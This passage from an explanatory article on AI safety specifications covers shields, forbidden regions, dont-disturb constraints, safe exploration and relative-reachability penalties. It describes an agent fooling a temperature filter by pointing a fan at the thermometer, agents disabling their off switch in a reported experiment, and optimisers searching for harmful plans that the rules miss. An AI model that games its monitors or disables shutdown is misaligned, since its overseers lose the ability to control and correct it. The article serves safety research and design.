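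For a highly capable agent, the number of harmful plans the rules miss matters much less than the reward those plans earn. Suppose there are 1,000 plans, 100 of them harmful, and the rules block 99 of those. An agent that picks at random from the remaining 901 does harm about once in 900 tries. An optimiser does harm every time if the one harmful plan left has the highest reward. A test with weaker agents could therefore make the rules look much better than they are.

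The argument fails if there is no gap. The water tank cannot overflow unless its level exceeds 100 litres, however the valves are moved, so even an ingenious agent cannot cause an overflow that the rule misses. The argument also fails if the gap offers too little reward. If compressing the logs freed 95 gigabytes, the agent would compress them even without any rules.

The agent also has less reason to exploit the gap if it does not need to maximise. An agent that needs to free only 30 gigabytes has no reason to prefer publishing the files to compressing the logs, though it might still pick the harmful plan by chance. Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further.

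Defining the region by states instead of actions can close many gaps at once. The rule "an exact copy of every research file must exist at all times" excludes the first three plans, if the filter looks ahead to the nightly clearance. It also excludes methods of destruction that nobody has listed. But it allows the agent to publish the files, because the copies on the website are exact.

Arbital recommends limiting an AI to approved kinds of strategy rather than letting it do anything that isn't on a list of bans. A shield's list of allowed actions does not meet this standard, because it includes every action that cannot lead to a listed failure. A list of approved options would exclude anything nobody had examined, even if it was harmless. The rule described earlier, which keeps a robot within the range of its sensors, comes closer to this standard.

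### Harm that the filter cannot observe

A second problem is that no forbidden region can rule out the leak of the published files if the state records which files exist but not who can read them. The designer has to realise that the state needs a variable for read access, and then add it.

Some harms have no simple description even when the relevant variables are available. Arbital's example is the single word "poisonous", which covers a set of molecules with a very complicated shape in the space of all molecules. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who receives it. A designer can substitute something easier to measure, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute may stop tracking the real harm once a system optimises against it. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate, especially for an agent that plans well.

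An agent may also change what the filter observes. Suppose an agent earns reward for work done in a server room, and the filter intervenes when the thermometer reads more than 30 degrees. If the agent points a fan at the thermometer, it might read 27 degrees while the room is at 33. The filter would then label the state as allowed even though the room is too hot. This failure comes from the abstraction, which assumes that the reading always matches the room's temperature, and not from the rule itself.

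One remedy is to include the thermometer and the fan in the world model, so that the verifier can predict the room's actual temperature and reject the plan before the agent moves the fan. Another is to make the equipment hard to tamper with. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss sensors, actuators and processors that come with physics-based proofs that they meet their specifications. These parts can be combined into larger systems, whose proofs build on those of the parts. A device could, for example, erase its private keys when it detects tampering, so that it could no longer sign its readings. They note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. Both remedies are needed, because an agent could make even a tamper-proof thermometer give a misleading reading by cooling the air around it.

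### Leaving things undisturbed

Designers who cannot list every harm might instead require the agent to leave the world much as it found it. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) proposed two requirements of this kind for programs that plan sequences of actions.

The first condition, dont-disturb(C), protects a condition C throughout a plan. Here c stands for any instance of C, such as the same condition applied to one particular file:

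if c is true at the start, c must be true after every action.

The second, restore(C), allows temporary changes:

if c is true at the start, c must be true at the end, unless the goal requires it to be false.

For example, an agent may uncompress a file to search it but must compress it again afterwards. Dont-disturb takes priority over the user's orders, which take priority over restore.

One of Weld and Etzioni's examples also involves a program that has to free disk space. The user tells the program to keep this condition true: "file f is on the backup tape or still exists". Before adding an action to its plan, the program checks the action's effects against the condition. If paper.tex is not on tape, deleting it would violate the condition, so the program must copy it to tape first or find another way to free the space. The check is quick because the time it takes grows only with the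 number of effects and the length of the condition.

Under Dont-disturb, the failure set contains every state in which a protected fact that was true at the start has become false. The agent can always satisfy any set of these constraints by doing nothing, so they are always consistent, unlike the two shields for the 7-litre tank.

Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent has complete information, can predict the exact effect of every action, and causes every change in the world. Doing nothing is safe only because of the last assumption. If a colleague deletes a protected file, the agent has technically violated the constraint without doing anything. An agent that tried to prevent such violations might tidy up while people were still working, which Weld and Etzioni expected users to find extremely annoying.

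The user still has to name what the agent must protect. If nobody mentions confidentiality, the agent can publish the files. Some goals also use things up. Weld and Etzioni point out that making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and that their conditions do not limit how many. An instruction to use as few as possible might force the agent to compare every plan that achieves its goal.

### Keeping a way back

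Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the list of protected facts with one requirement, that the agent must be able to return to where it started. They imagine that someone recalls the agent at a random time T. A policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r such that

E[probability that π_r leads from S_T back to s₀] ≥ δ,

where s₀ is the starting state and S_T is the state at the recall. The average E is over everything the agent might do before the recall and over its beliefs about how the environment works. With δ = 0.98, it must have at least a 98 per cent chance of getting back.

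They argue that a set of safe states cannot replace this definition, because the same action in the same state can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one. If each trip across a patch of sand has a 2 per cent chance of trapping a rover, a rover that crosses five times has a 90 per cent chance of staying free, but one that crosses 100 times has only a 13 per cent chance. As with the icy yards, a shield could handle this by adding the number of crossings, or the risk already taken, to the state.

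Like the robot that might be in either of two corridors, the rover also needs a single return policy that does not depend on knowing which environment it is in, even if a way back certainly exists. Using average probabilities causes a different error. If a slope is equally likely to be always climbable or never climbable, a model that gives each attempt a 50 per cent chance predicts that the rover will succeed if it keeps trying, when it actually has a 50 per cent chance of being stuck for ever.

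Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known. They therefore used a stricter condition that a program can check. Their simulated rover explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. It could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and be unable to leave.

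| Required chance of return | Information gained |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover without a safety condition learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Planning each step took about 6 seconds with the 98 per cent requirement and under 2 seconds without it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later offered similar guarantees of return with less computation.

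Defining safety as the ability to return works for a rover whose main danger is getting stuck, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of harm. The rover's state here is essentially its position, so it could crush an instrument on its way and still get home. Including the instrument in the state solves this problem, but it also makes any irreversible change a violation, even a useful one.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes problems with trying to prevent irreversible effects. A strict rule against them would forbid making an omelette. A penalty for making the starting state unreachable is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to spare the rest. The penalty also gives the agent an incentive to take sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it, because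 eating it is irreversible.

### Counting lost options

Krakovna and colleagues instead penalise the agent for the options it destroys. Let R(x; y) measure how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. In the simplest version, R is the highest probability of ever reaching y. Relative reachability compares the current state s with a baseline state b that would have come about without the agent's action:

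d(s; b) = (1/N) Σ max{R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0},

where the sum covers all N possible states y. The agent's reward falls by β · d, where β is a weight chosen by the designer.

Suppose a room contains three vases, each intact or broken, and the agent can break them but not repair them. All eight possible states are reachable while the vases are intact. Breaking one vase leaves four reachable, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75 and breaking all three gives 0.875, whereas the simpler penalty is 1 in every case. However, each extra vase adds only half as much as the one before. In a room with a hundred vases, the tenth would add less than 0.001, so a plain average over states would soon stop protecting the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could help, but somebody must then decide which states matter.

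The choice of baseline also causes problems. Comparing the present with the starting state makes the agent take the sushi. Comparing it with a world in which the agent never acted can make the agent undo what it was rewarded for. In one test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reached the end and broke. The agent then put the vase back, because the vase was broken in the baseline world. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing for that one step, and project both results forwards to catch delayed effects. With this baseline, relative reachability led to the desired behaviour in all three of their main test environments.

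These were small grid worlds, and the researchers tuned β in each one using a measure of good behaviour that the agent could not observe. A designer cannot do that without already knowing what good behaviour looks like. The exact calculation compares all pairs of states, which is impossible in a large environment. Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway.

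A more serious weakness for capable agents is that the formula counts only losses. An agent that takes control of a power grid can reach more states than before, and if it loses none, its penalty is zero. In one experiment, where the baseline was the agent never acting, agents disabled their off switch when the penalty counted only losses but left it alone when the penalty counted gains too. However, penalising gains can also discourage improvements that people want.

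### A partial region as one layer of protection

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise a goal subject to a list of exclusions, because that design looks doomed for many other reasons. He preferred systems that do not maximise an explicit goal. Yudkowsky expected advanced agents to end up maximising something over a rich set of options whatever their designers intended. They therefore disagreed about which systems people will build, but neither defended a list of exclusions as protection against a powerful maximiser. Yet a reinforcement learner behind a shield is trained to maximise reward outside an excluded region. As the condition in the worked example shows, such a learner also needs a reward that makes harmless behaviour more attractive than any harm the region does not cover.

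Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend several layers of protection, including tests and a trusted backup system that takes over when observations contradict the world model. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 uses and their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. This calculation works better for accidents than for a capable optimiser, which may search for a plan that gets past both. Extra layers still help if they close gaps the agent could exploit for reward or give people time to notice what it is doing.

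Some forbidden regions are valuable even though they cover only some harms, and specifying them doesn't require a complete theory of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues list DNA synthesisers that provably cannot produce certain pathogens, computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI hardware that works only in a permitted place or for a limited time. Each protects against one route to disaster, whatever the agent's goals are. An agent barred from one synthesiser may look for an unrestricted one, so the protection also depends on how many synthesisers are restricted.
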